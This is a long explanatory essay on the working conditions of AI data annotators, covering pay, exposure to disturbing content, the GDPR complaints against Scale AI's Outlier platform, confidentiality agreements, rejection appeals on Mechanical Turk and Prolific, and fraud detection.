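These medians describe advertised pay, not actual earnings. An advertisement doesn't show how many people the platform will hire or how many hours they will get. A job board also benefits when the work looks attractive, although this one publishes its lowest rates as well as its highest.

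Judging by Mercor's figures, its contractors may get few hours of work, so a high hourly rate needn't mean a high income. If Mercor's payments were split equally, each contractor would get $133 a day, which is less than an hour and a half's pay at its average rate of $95 an hour. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different dates and some people surely work much more than others.

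Katya had the same experience on a smaller scale. According to the feature on 凤凰网, the LinkedIn post that first caught her attention advertised copywriting work from $45 an hour. Two eight-hour days at that rate would come to $720, which is good money for two days but very little to live on once the project stops. Bianet likewise describes a market where rates reach $150 an hour or more but even the most qualified people are easy to discard.

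Companies can also cut the rate. Some data labellers in Mercor's part of the industry took a 24 per cent pay cut shortly before the 2025 holidays. Whether a cut is unfair depends partly on what people had reason to expect. A lower rate for a new project is a new offer, but lowering the rate halfway through a project takes advantage of people who have already done the unpaid training. A company that does this should at least give notice and keep paying the old rate until people finish the work they have started.

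Experts' rates also make low pay elsewhere harder to defend, because AI developers can evidently afford to pay for data they value. That doesn't mean all annotation work is worth $400 an hour, but it makes it less believable that a developer couldn't afford another 14 cents for a 60-cent task.

### Whether better pay produces better data

Campaigners often argue that clients should pay more because they will get better data. In a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, American legislators warned that low wages and constant surveillance "risk the quality of the AI systems". If low wages alone had this effect, clients could raise them out of self-interest.

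In 2009 Mason and Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to put traffic-camera images in the right order. Workers who earned more per task completed more tasks, but their answers were no more accurate. Workers in every pay group thought the work was worth somewhat more than they had received, which suggests that what people are paid shapes what they consider fair.

Tying pay to accuracy can improve the quality of work. In experiments published in 2015, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that people did better at proofreading when they could earn a bonus for good work. A bonus is most likely to help when extra effort improves the result. For example, someone can find more typing errors by reading a page twice, but a second look may not help them make out a blurred word.

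Bonuses also make pay less certain. *From Text to Trust* offered a base payment of $1.20 and another $1 to anyone who got more than 85 per cent of the predictions right. At the median time of 9.3 minutes, that came to about $14.20 an hour with the bonus and $7.70 without it. Such a bonus is acceptable if the base payment is already fair. Otherwise, people who try hard at a difficult task can end up underpaid.

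Working conditions may matter more for quality than the pay rate. In the American union survey, 69 per cent of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A client who doubled the piece rate but kept a five-minute limit on a three-hour video would still get bad ratings. One fact checker guessed that bad instructions caused three-quarters of all unusable work, and *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that the way requesters choose and manage annotators undermines the quality of their data.

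The pay experiments used short, simple tasks, so they're a poor guide to long, skilled work like Katya's. Higher pay might help with such work by attracting more skilled people or keeping them. A useful experiment would randomly assign annotators to different hourly rates on a similar task, give them all enough time, and have experts judge the results without knowing each annotator's rate.

Fair pay shouldn't depend on whether higher pay improves the work. If an annotator labels images just as accurately for $3 an hour as for $6, the client has no commercial reason to pay her more, but she needs the money just as much.

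## What annotators must be told and what they can refuse

A fair hourly rate doesn't settle whether an annotator should have to look at crime-scene photographs, let a platform record her screen, or help an army choose targets. University ethics boards expect researchers to ask participants about such things, but a commercial annotator usually gives her consent by clicking "accept" on a long set of terms. That click can cover four quite different matters:

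- the content she will see
- what the platform records about her
- who the client is and what the data is for
- how other people will release or reuse her work

She might reasonably accept some of these and refuse others. Someone who can cope with violent videos may still not want Facebook to know she is watching them.

### What disturbing content does to people

Most research on psychological harm concerns content moderators, who decide what to remove from social media. Their work overlaps a lot with annotation, since both can involve sorting horrible material into categories all day.

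*I've Seen Enough* (2025), one of the more careful studies, covers international contractors and American moderators, and compares the Americans with people who did technical support or data labelling. The researchers collected data between June 2021 and August 2024 using clinical diagnostic interviews, which are better evidence of illness than a questionnaire about stress. They conclude that moderation may put some workers at higher risk of mental health problems.

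The researchers don't conclude that the work causes those problems. They assessed no one before the job began, so people who were already unwell may have been more likely to take the job or stay in it. A stronger study would interview recruits before their first shift and again months later.

The most disturbing material may do the most harm. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research finding that moderators who reviewed images of child sexual abuse had intrusive thoughts, emotional numbness, and symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress at levels comparable to those of emergency responders.

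Red-teamers may face an added strain because they have to invent harmful material as well as look at it. There is little psychological research on them. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of people who red-team generative AI, participants consistently said their organisations didn't acknowledge how hard the work was on them. Some felt complicit in their colleagues' suffering. Interviews can't show how common such distress is, but these suggest managers may not hear about it unless they ask.

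The problem will probably grow because, as *Locating Risk* (2025) points out, when software takes over routine annotation, more of the work left for people involves hate speech, trauma and simulated abuse.

### Whether warnings and other safeguards help

Scale AI told AFP that it always warns people about disturbing topics in advance. A useful warning has to be specific, because "sensitive content" could mean swearing or a beheading, and people differ in what they can bear. Someone who has lost a brother to suicide might manage pornography but not posts about self-harm.

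Some workers are given job descriptions that hide what the work is. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, examined employment documents from four people who had worked for Sama or Teleperformance, a large outsourcing company based in Paris. One was told at hiring that the job would only involve translation, and the contract called them a customer representative. One Sama worker's description of duties included an instruction to "resolve inquiries empathetically", but never used the words "content moderation" or mentioned traumatic material.

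Four people's documents can't show how widespread this is. Five of the seven researchers are affiliated with the African Content Moderators Union, so they are not neutral in the dispute. But the documents came from the companies' own files, which makes them hard to dismiss.

A warning doesn't protect annotators who go ahead because they need the money. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) therefore recommends limiting daily exposure, letting annotators opt out, offering mental health support and spreading difficult tasks across a team. *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on detecting toxic memes, limited annotators to 50 memes a day and held a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. These precautions are sensible and inexpensive, but they weren't experiments, so they don't show that 50 memes a day is safe or that the sessions helped.

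The usual safeguards also have limits. Blurring an image may be enough for someone who only has to say whether it contains nudity, but Ephantus Kanyugi's colleagues had to see wounds clearly to outline them. Rotation reduces the amount each person sees but exposes more people. A client with 10,000 violent images can show 2,000 each to five annotators or 200 each to fifty. Using fifty is better if harm builds up with repetition, but worse if a single image can distress someone for years. Counselling mostly starts after the harm is done, and annotators may not confide in a counsellor their employer pays.

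*Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that research on protecting people from disturbing content has focused on full-time moderators, while crowdworkers are less likely to have a human resources department or mental health support. A content warning needs to be good because it is the only safeguard many crowdworkers have.

### The complaints against Outlier

The most detailed dispute over what platforms record began on 27 October 2026, when noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint is on behalf of one Outlier worker. Scale has no main office in the EU,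 so no single country's regulator takes the lead, and the workers complained where they live.

The complaints first accuse Scale of letting other companies track people at work. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) lists TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and the analytics companies Sprig and Datadog among the services involved. The trackers allegedly send these companies IP addresses, identifiers and details of the pages people have open.

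Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale may find this hard to answer, since it says it monitors people partly to keep clients' work confidential. Facebook's owner, Meta, is a client of Scale and owns 49 per cent of it, so a tracker could send Meta information about people whose work Meta already pays for.

Identity checks are the second grievance. Outlier requires people to send identity documents and a video of their face to the company Persona. According to the complaints, the checks are invasive, and Scale repeats them without explaining why. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb objects that people have to go through the checks to earn money.

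Another allegation in the complaints is that Scale ignored requests for data. The GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of what it holds about them, and noyb says four contributors asked and got no answer. This should be the easiest allegation to check, because it depends only on whether Scale replied.

noyb wants the regulators to fine Scale and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

### The research behind the complaints

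Much of the evidence comes from DiPLab, a Paris research group that studies work on digital platforms. It worked with the engineering team Reversing.Works and with Intérêt à Agir, a French organisation that brings public-interest lawsuits. In *AI Workers' rights litigation*, Le Bonniec and Casilli describe a plan to interview 30 AI trainers in 12 EU countries, collect more than 50 internal training documents, analyse what data the platform sends, and then take legal action.

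The finished study seems to have been somewhat larger. A ChatGPT-written summary in Hetzscholdt (2026), *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, lists about 35 interviews in 13 European countries, browser traffic from 11 workers, and 94 annotation manuals. DiPLab found that one record of a worker's activity was detailed enough to reconstruct the whole session as a video.

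Browser traffic is good evidence that a worker's computer sent data to a particular company, but it doesn't prove what the worker had agreed to or what the company did with the data. Outlier says it lets people choose which cookies to accept, so regulators will need Scale's records of those choices. Eleven workers are also too few to show how many of Outlier's more than 900,000 freelancers have had the same experience.

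The researchers planned from the start to go to court, which is a reason to be sceptical of their legal conclusions. That plan matters less for the traffic records, because an engineer working for Scale could check them.

### What Scale discloses

Rijo reports that Scale called the complaints unfounded and inaccurate, and said that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. According to Popular AI, Scale also told Reuters that its checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidentiality and ensure accurate payment. It said that contributors turn on the screen recorder themselves, and that Scale doesn't sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models.

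Preventing fraud is a reasonable aim, since a qualified doctor could pass Outlier's tests and then rent the account to someone with no medical training. That risk could justify checking who is using an account, perhaps more than once, but it doesn't explain why TikTok would need any information.

Scale is right that it discloses a lot, but someone who read the terms carefully when she joined in 2024 could still have been surprised a year later. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) tells contributors that Persona may check their identity when they sign up and "at regular intervals thereafter". Scale may keep measurements of their faces for up to two years after they last use the service, and it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks. An earlier version, Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), last updated in July 2024, already mentioned the advertising networks, but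 it said only that Outlier might ask for proof of identity "in certain instances" and did not mention measuring faces at regular intervals.

A company can also disclose a practice without getting consent to it. Popular AI found that Scale's August 2026 notice gives the company's "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as the legal basis for screen monitoring. On some projects the tool captures the screen about once a minute, and the images can include other tabs and personal messages. Scale normally deletes them after seven days. Automated detections can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay, in severe cases because of a single image.

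Contributors may refuse the monitoring and stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

### Why EU law doubts consent given in order to earn

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but only if the person gives it freely. That is doubtful if the company makes a contract depend on consent to a use of data the contract doesn't need. A platform needs an annotator's bank details to pay her, for example, but it can pay her without telling LinkedIn what she is working on.

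The GDPR's idea of consent differs from the one in Zwolinski's defence of sweatshop jobs. If an annotator accepts the trackers because she needs the work, Zwolinski could fairly say that she prefers being tracked to having no job. Under the GDPR, the question is in effect whether she would have agreed to the trackers if the job hadn't depended on them. Her acceptance of the job and the trackers together is very weak evidence either way.

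A company that relies on legitimate interests must weigh its needs against those of the people it monitors. Scale would have a decent case for taking occasional screenshots on a project that pays by the hour. The case is weaker for capturing private messages and weakest for advertising, where EU rules on cookies generally require consent anyway.

Scale's use of people's faces to check their identity is harder to defend. The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not an exception, yet Scale's 2025 policy gives them as its basis for identity checks, while acknowledging that some places may treat the data as biometric. If regulators decide that the data is biometric, Scale will need explicit consent or another exception. To ensure that consent is freely given, Scale could let people show their passport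 to a member of staff on a video call instead. The policy mentions an alternative to Persona's check, but only "under certain circumstances".

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have ruled on the complaints. A decision could also matter outside Europe, because legislatures elsewhere often look to the EU when they write digital rights for workers (*Data Laws at Work*, 2025). Convention No. 193, by contrast, requires notice of automated monitoring but not consent.

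### Non-disclosure agreements

Annotators can sometimes use the GDPR even if they live outside Europe. Tighanimine and colleagues helped five people who had worked for Sama and Teleperformance in Africa request their files, on the grounds that both companies have offices in the EU. The process took from November 2024 to March 2025 and required repeated follow-ups. Four of the five received contracts, and the two from Sama also received the non-disclosure agreements they had signed.

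Sama didn't give workers copies of their confidentiality agreements when it hired them. The first copy one worker later received was missing a page with eight of the 17 clauses. The agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations. They stayed in force for five years after the job ended and allowed Sama to seek a court order against anyone who broke them. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the agreements prevent workers from discussing even their own hours and tasks.

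Some secrecy is fair. A client may be testing a product it hasn't announced, and annotators may see photographs of people who never expected strangers to look at them. A confidentiality agreement can protect the client and the people photographed while still letting annotators talk about their pay, hours and health. It should certainly let them tell a therapist what they saw at work.

Broad confidentiality agreements also make it harder for the next recruit to give informed consent. People who have done a job know best what it is like, and a recruit who can't hear from them has only the company's description.

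### Military work and training one's own replacement

Katya's managers never told her who "the client" was. Some annotators have strong reasons to want to know. In May 2026, according to Rijo, Scale announced that the US Department of War had raised the ceiling of an agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million. This doesn't show that anyone on Outlier does military work, but a freelancer who outlines trucks in aerial photographs couldn't easily tell whether the data would be used to plan roads or pick targets.

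Some people would refuse to help pick targets, and others would be proud to do it. If an annotator doesn't know the purpose of a task, we can't tell from her decision to take it whether she would object. Respect for her choice may justify the pay she agreed to, but it can't justify using her work for a purpose she didn't know about.

Many annotators also think they are automating their own professions. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* reports that most of the Outlier workers interviewed in the UK, the US and Australia believed they had been training their replacements. One artist described "internalised shame and guilt" about it.

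An annotator can have a good reason not to do a task herself, even though the platform will often give it to somebody else if she refuses. Similarly, a doctor can have a good reason not to take part in executions, even if she knows that another doctor will.

A better objection is that nobody knows every way a general-purpose model will be used. Katya's rubrics might improve a chatbot that a hospital, an army and her former employer all use. A client can't list every future use, but it knows what the current project is for and whether it already sells the model to the military.

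It could disclose that much without giving its name. A notice might read "aerial images for military use" or "training a model to write advertisements", and annotators could draw their own conclusions. Clients on Outlier aren't always secret. In *Behind the Face of AI*, a comic about working as human chatbots, Clara and B (2026), two anonymous trainers in France, say they work for a large social media company.

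Sometimes telling annotators the purpose of a task in advance would spoil the data. In Munir and colleagues' study of ambiguous posts, the introduction for the control group didn't mention lived experience, because the researchers wanted to see how people rated the posts without that prompt. A commercial client with a similar reason could ask someone independent to approve the omission, and could tell the annotators the purpose afterwards.

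### What happens to the work afterwards

Outlier's terms give the company all rights in whatever contributors produce, according to DeleteMe's *Is Outlier AI a Scam?*. Where the law doesn't allow that, contributors grant a permanent licence instead. Most people would probably mind losing the rights to a recording of their voice more than losing the rights to an outline of a truck.

Scale AI's assurance about not training customers' models on personal data is hard to interpret. The company says in its policy that contributions may reveal characteristics of a person's voice, face and eyes, and that it may share contributions with customers and other users. If the task is to record yourself reading aloud, the recording is both your personal data and the product. The policy allows for a separate written agreement in such cases, and Scale should always require one.

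Removing names protects people less when they write about themselves. Munir and colleagues removed identifiers before releasing their data, but the participants were born in 23 countries and had to explain each rating in at least 50 words. A detail about migration or religion could be enough for a friend to recognise the writer. The researchers also showed some participants' anonymised ratings and explanations to others, and ran their chatbot on two outside companies' services. People would want to know all this before deciding how much to reveal.

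Removing one person's contribution from a dataset is very hard once strangers have downloaded it or a client has trained a model on it. Annotators should therefore hear before they start who will receive their work, whether anyone may publish it, and the last day they can exercise their right to withdraw.

### What a real power to refuse needs

Annotators need this information before they put time or effort into the job. An annotator who first learns about violent videos after a background check and two hours of unpaid tests has a strong reason to carry on regardless. Mercor offered Katya her second project 45 minutes before the induction call. A single page could describe the content, monitoring, purpose and reuse, with a few sample tasks, and annotators should have at least a day to read it.

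She also needs other work available. Scale lets people decline screen monitoring and work on other projects, but that helps little in a week when every project with work requires monitoring. Platforms could show whether people can refuse and still get work by publishing how many paid hours they offer to those who refuse monitoring and to those who accept it. When someone refuses, a vendor can simply move them to another task at the same pay.

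Annotators shouldn't lose money or future work for refusing a task. Suppose an annotator gets 60 posts an hour at 20 cents each and skips 15 that describe rape. She earns $9 instead of $12, and if skipping also lowers her accuracy score, she may lose a bonus or the next project. Clients can avoid this by paying by the hour and leaving skipped items out of the score. Scale says people can stop a disturbing task at any time, but they have little freedom to do so if they earn nothing for an unfinished attempt, like the former Outlier annotator who had to make a chatbot misbehave.

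Clients may worry that annotators will refuse tasks just because they are difficult. They could ask annotators to choose in advance which kinds of content they won't handle, so that nobody could refuse, for example, a sentence about tax because it is hard.

One person's refusal can increase someone else's burden. In *Organization Matters*, a red-teamer described a team where men who said they were uncomfortable with pornographic material left or moved to other work. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave the job to them. A fair policy must let everyone refuse on the same terms. If too few people then agree to do the work, the client can raise the pay, reduce the amount of material or leave some of it unlabelled.

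## Whether complaint and appeal channels protect annotators

The right to refuse a task doesn't help an annotator who has already done it and can't get paid. She needs someone to complain to. Three kinds of channel exist, and they do different jobs:

- Questions and comments let her tell the client that an instruction is confusing or a page is broken, ideally before she has done much work.
- An appeal asks someone to reverse a decision, such as a rejection or the closure of her account.
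- A public rating warns other annotators about a requester but doesn't get her own money back.

### A rejected batch on Mechanical Turk

Sherry Stanley, who later became the first worker to lead Turkopticon's organising, once did about 80 simple tasks for a requester on Mechanical Turk, then stopped to see whether the requester would approve them. When she next checked, the requester had rejected all of them. According to Irani, Stanley wrote to the requester and then to Amazon, and neither replied.

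Amazon's rules gave workers little basis for challenging a rejection. Under the last version of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, requesters could reject work only for "good cause", but the agreement didn't define the term and Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes. A requester who rejected work didn't have to pay for it but still owned it, because ownership passed when the worker did the task.

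Requesters had to give a reason for rejecting work, but Silberman and Irani report in *Operating an employer reputation system* that some typed only "X" or a full stop. The only remedy that Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* listed for a rejection was to write to the requester through a form that revealed the worker's name and email address.

Workers could also have little time to object. A requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject a task, but according to guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the requester could reverse a rejection only if the worker had submitted the task in the last 30 days. If a requester rejected a task on day 29, the worker had about a day to notice and get the decision reversed, and Amazon warned that a reply might take a few days.

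One rule did favour workers, because Amazon automatically approved their work if the requester did nothing for 30 days. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), Amazon kept this rule when it shut the platform, giving requesters until 30 October to review outstanding tasks and approving the rest.

### The same dispute on Prolific

On Prolific the researcher still makes the first decision on whether to reject a submission, but the platform limits the reasons. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows rejection for failed attention checks or obvious lack of effort, but not for slowness, a technical fault or a low accuracy score. A researcher may exclude an inaccurate participant from the analysis but still has to pay her. Prolific also forbids rejecting someone only because her completion code is missing or wrong, a problem that Mechanical Turk workers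 described in the Dynamo guidelines.

Prolific's rule on speed is generous to annotators. Researchers may reject people for speed only if they finish more than three standard deviations faster than the mean. If a study takes 10 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4, the cut-off is minus 2 minutes, so nobody can be rejected under this rule. But Prolific also automatically flags exceptionally fast submissions, and it doesn't publish the cut-off for those.

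Researchers have to reject submissions one at a time, and each study has a default limit on rejections, according to Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* Anything they haven't reviewed after 21 days is approved automatically. A participant who thinks a rejection is wrong can then take these steps:

1. She messages the researcher and allows seven days for a reply.
2. If that fails, she opens a dispute through Prolific's help chatbot.
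3. Prolific reviews the case against its rejection policy.
4. If she wins, she gets paid and the rejection no longer counts against her. If she loses, the decision is final unless she has new evidence.

This is much better than writing to a requester who can ignore her, but it still has gaps. Prolific warns that it may not separately notify people who lose, and someone who doesn't know why she lost can't easily tell what new evidence would help. Prolific tells researchers to delete the data of anyone who withdraws consent, but its instructions on rejection don't mention deletion, so a researcher may be able to refuse payment and keep the answers.

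Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?* also asks participants to contact the researcher or Prolific before they contact an ethics board. That's reasonable for a missing £2 payment, but participants harmed by a study should be able to go straight to the board.

### What a mass rejection does to a worker's record

Mechanical Turk gave each worker an approval rating, the percentage of her tasks that requesters had approved, and requesters used it to decide who could see their tasks. If a worker has done 1,000 tasks with a rating of 99 per cent and one requester wrongly rejects 100 more, her rating falls to 90 per cent. If most requesters require 95 per cent, she needs 1,100 approvals in a row to qualify for their tasks again, and she has to earn them from requesters who accept lower ratings. The same 100 rejections would lower the rating of a worker who had done 100,000 tasks only from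 99 to 98.9 per cent.

In August 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected more than 70,000 tasks because of a mistake in its own code, according to Turkopticon's *On the AI insights Issue*. The tasks paid a penny each, about $700 in total, and the damage to workers' ratings probably cost them more. Irani reports that Amazon eventually admitted the rejections were wrong but refused to compensate anyone or correct the ratings.

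Turkopticon had already asked Amazon to count only the first 10 or so rejections a day towards a worker's rating when a requester rejects everything. The worker with 1,000 tasks would then have kept a rating of 98 per cent. Requesters could still have refused to pay for bad work, so it's hard to see what they would have lost.

Some mass rejections happen because software rejects work without human review. TurkPrime, a tool for running studies on Mechanical Turk, used to reject workers automatically when their completion codes didn't match, so a researcher who set up a study wrongly could reject a large group by accident. According to CloudResearch's *New safety feature*, the software still approves correct codes automatically, but a person now has to make any rejection.

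### Losing an account

Amazon's Mechanical Turk agreement allowed it to close a worker's account "immediately without notice for any reason". This affected AI training because Mechanical Turk workers also labelled data for Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth service. The agreement provided no internal appeal. A worker who lost her account also lost access to the information in it, including any records that might have helped her contest the decision. If Amazon closed the account for a breach of its rules, it could keep her remaining balance.

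She could take Amazon to arbitration or a small claims court, but the agreement limited its liability to the fees it had earned from her work over the previous year. If she had earned $5,000 in that year and Amazon's fee was 20 per cent, she could recover at most $1,000, even if she had lost a full year's income.

Some of the decisions were automated. Amazon's identity check usually took a few minutes, and a failure was final. Kauffman recalls that security systems could also ban people for sharing an internet address, including relatives in the same house.

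Newer platforms are no easier to judge from outside. Scale can suspend an Outlier annotator over a single screenshot, but neither Scale nor Mercor seems to publish how many people appeal or how many get their accounts back. Prolific promises in *What are authenticity checks?* that staff will review a case before it puts an account on hold over repeated flags for suspected AI use. But Prolific can also temporarily bar someone from studies, and its support team can't lift or shorten that restriction even if the flags were wrong.

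### Whether appeals succeed

Nobody seems to have measured how often annotators win appeals. In the wave of payment-related suspensions on Mechanical Turk, 305 workers contacted Turkopticon within about two weeks, and Computer Weekly found that a few dozen got their accounts back in about the same time. More may have succeeded later. Turkopticon has helped to fix 1,000 or more mistaken suspensions, which suggests that it helps to have an organisation argue a worker's case, but that figure doesn't show how many workers failed, or gave up without asking anyone.

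Even workers affected by the same incident can get different results. Turkopticon's *Mass rejections are still very real* describes a mass rejection by one requester. Some workers later had their rejections reversed, some saw no change, and others found that the work had disappeared from their accounts, all without being told why.

### How Turkopticon's ratings worked

Irani surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in 2008 and heard about low pay, slow payment, requesters who didn't reply and arbitrary rejections. Since Amazon offered no way to rate requesters, she and Six Silberman built a browser extension that showed each requester's scores for pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication next to its tasks. By January 2016 workers had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters.

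*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) found that ratings of requesters contained useful information. One research assistant chose tasks from requesters with good ratings, bad ratings or none. A second, who couldn't see the ratings, did every task as carefully as possible. Well-rated requesters rejected about 1 per cent of this work and badly rated ones about 7 per cent. After accounting for rejections, the second assistant earned $2.83 an hour from well-rated requesters and just under $2 from the others.

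The two groups advertised almost the same pay per task, so a worker couldn't have seen the gap in hourly pay from the advertised rate. Tasks that took longer accounted for about 80 per cent of that gap, and rejections accounted for the rest.

Benson and colleagues also tested whether a good reputation helps requesters. They set up 36 fake requesters, gave some of them good or bad reviews, and offered workers 20 cents to pick out the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Well-rated requesters received work about twice as fast as badly rated ones, and the work was no less accurate. Using an earlier estimate of how workers respond to pay, the researchers calculated that a badly rated requester would have to offer 59 cents to recruit as quickly as a well-rated one. Silberman and Irani call the research "ethically fraught but instructive", which seems fair, since workers were relying on those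 reviews to avoid being cheated.

Workers who followed Turkopticon's ratings could earn about 40 per cent more, but this does not show that Turkopticon raised pay across the platform. Good requesters posted a limited number of tasks, which would have run out sooner if everyone had followed the ratings. Even the higher rate was far below the American minimum wage.

The system had other weaknesses. Only about 1,000 people a month were posting reviews in early 2016, and they disagreed about what deserved five stars. Some reviewers used the site to harass requesters, sometimes because of a misunderstanding. A requester with a terrible rating could start again under another name. Amazon later made this harder by requiring a unique tax number, yet after the AI Insights affair an Amazon representative asked Turkopticon's organisers whether they knew that company's new name.

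Ratings are even harder to use on the newer platforms. Katya couldn't have warned anyone about her client because she didn't know its name. Annotators there could rate the platform or the project manager, but not the people who set the budget.

### Whether annotators' comments improve the data

Comments from workers would probably help. *Taking A HIT* (2016) analysed 437 comments that Mechanical Turk workers posted about the participation agreement, and traced unfair rejections to badly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors and malicious requesters. The first three also produce bad data, and workers will often notice them before the requester does.

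Annotators may keep quiet if they expect to be penalised for speaking up. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and concluded that annotators in insecure work often give the answer they think the requester wants, rather than their honest judgement, to avoid losing money. A client who wants to know whether a joke is offensive may instead get annotators' guesses about the client's own opinion.

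But no controlled study seems to have tested whether comments make labels better. Gao and colleagues' workshops had no comparison group. A proper test would give two randomly assigned groups of annotators the same draft instructions, revise one group's copy in response to its comments, and have experts judge both groups' labels. The other group's copy would need as much editing, done without using its comments, because otherwise any improvement might come from the extra editing.

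### Fraud and false accusations

Clients do have a problem with fraud. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports an "alarming rate" of answers that seemed to come from bots in a Prolific study run without protection against them. A developer who pays for human judgements and unknowingly gets a chatbot's has wasted the money, and may train a model on another model's mistakes.

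Cheating also hurts honest annotators. Silberman and Irani quote an argument that requesters who can't tell good workers from bad ones pay everyone as if they were bad, which drives the good ones away. So honest annotators have their own reasons to want cheats caught, provided the checks are accurate.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) tested detectors of AI-written text and found that one open-source detector wrongly flagged roughly 30 to 78 per cent of human writing, depending on the conditions. GPTZero, a commercial detector, made fewer errors on human writing, but in most cases it missed around half or more of the AI text that another program had disguised. A client who relied on GPTZero would catch annotators who submitted unaltered AI text but miss many who disguised it.

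Prolific checks for AI-written answers by monitoring behaviour such as pasting text or switching tabs. Gordon (2026) reports in *Authenticity checks*, an article on Prolific's own tests, that the check wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of genuine submissions and that 98.7 per cent of flagged submissions did involve AI.

The second figure depends on how many people cheat. Both figures can be true only if roughly 30 per cent or more of the test submissions involved AI. If only 20 of 1,000 submissions involve AI and the check catches them all, it will also flag about six of the 980 honest ones, so nearly a quarter of the people flagged will be innocent.

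Small error rates also add up for people who do this work every day. At 0.6 per cent, someone who honestly completes 200 checked studies has about a 70 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are random. But the errors may not be random. A person who always drafts her answers in another window could keep triggering the check, and repeated flags lead to a restriction.

Prolific has a separate check for AI agents that complete whole studies. Gordon compared it with other methods on 125 people and five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times:

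| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |

The perfect score comes from the company that sells the check, and with no errors in 125 people, the true rate of false flags could still be about 2 per cent. The result for attention checks is more worrying, because they caught fewer than a third of the agents and wrongly flagged one person in seven, even though Prolific had picked people with its highest approval ratings. Yet failing attention checks is an accepted reason for refusing to pay.

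### Reasons and human review

Clients worry that explaining a flag will teach cheats how to avoid the next one. Prolific has had to consider how much to reveal, and Banks (2025), in *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection*, notes that Prolific's wider quality system combines more than 50 signals. Prolific can explain a flag without publishing them all. A notice such as "You pasted text into question 4" gives an honest annotator a specific claim to answer and reveals little that Prolific hasn't already made public.

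A better objection is that handling complaints costs too much. One requester told Silberman and Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. That may well be true for a five-cent task, but not for an account that someone relies on for income, or for 70,000 rejections with the same cause. *Taking A HIT* suggests letting workers dispute such rejections together, so that one person could examine the fault once for everybody.

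A human reviewer also needs to see the disputed answers. Prolific tells researchers that it doesn't see participants' submissions when it runs these checks, only the result. This protects privacy, but it means anyone at Prolific handling a dispute must get the answers from the researcher or participant, or else rely on the score that caused the dispute.

When evidence of cheating is doubtful, the client can pay the annotator and leave out her data. Ohio University's *Using Third Party/Crowdsourcing Platforms for Participant Recruitment and Study Distribution* recommends removing unusable data instead of rejecting people. Always paying suspected cheats would attract more of them, so a platform could pay after a first doubtful flag and have a person investigate if the flags continue. Article 15 of Convention No. 193 won't secure this for annotators when a person, rather than software, rejects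 their work.

### What a working channel needs

Most of the evidence comes from channels that failed, which is a weaker guide than a successful one would be. Still, the failures point to some fairly specific requirements:

- Annotators can report a broken task and get the whole batch paused.
- The person who decides an appeal didn't make the original decision, can see the work, and can reverse the result.
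- A successful appeal restores the annotator's rating as well as her pay, however late the mistake comes to light.
- People affected by the same error can appeal together.
- An annotator who loses her account keeps access to her records and the money she has earned.

Fairwork's ratings show which platforms have a proper appeals process, but not how often appeals succeed. Platforms should publish how many appeals they receive, how long they take and how many succeed. Even those figures would leave out annotators who never appeal because the task was worth only five cents or because they are afraid of the requester. An independent reviewer could find such cases by rechecking a random sample of rejections. If 60 out of 400 were wrong and only five of those annotators had appealed, the platform could have granted all five appeals and still left the other 55 without pay they had earned.

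## Who answers for conditions in a chain of contractors

A good appeals process can correct a platform's mistake, but it helps much less when the problem is a budget, deadline or type of content that the client chose, because the people handling the appeal didn't make that decision and may not be able to change it. Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya is an unusually well-documented example because a reporter saw both the contract price and the payslips.

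### Sama's work for OpenAI

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to catch such text in ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

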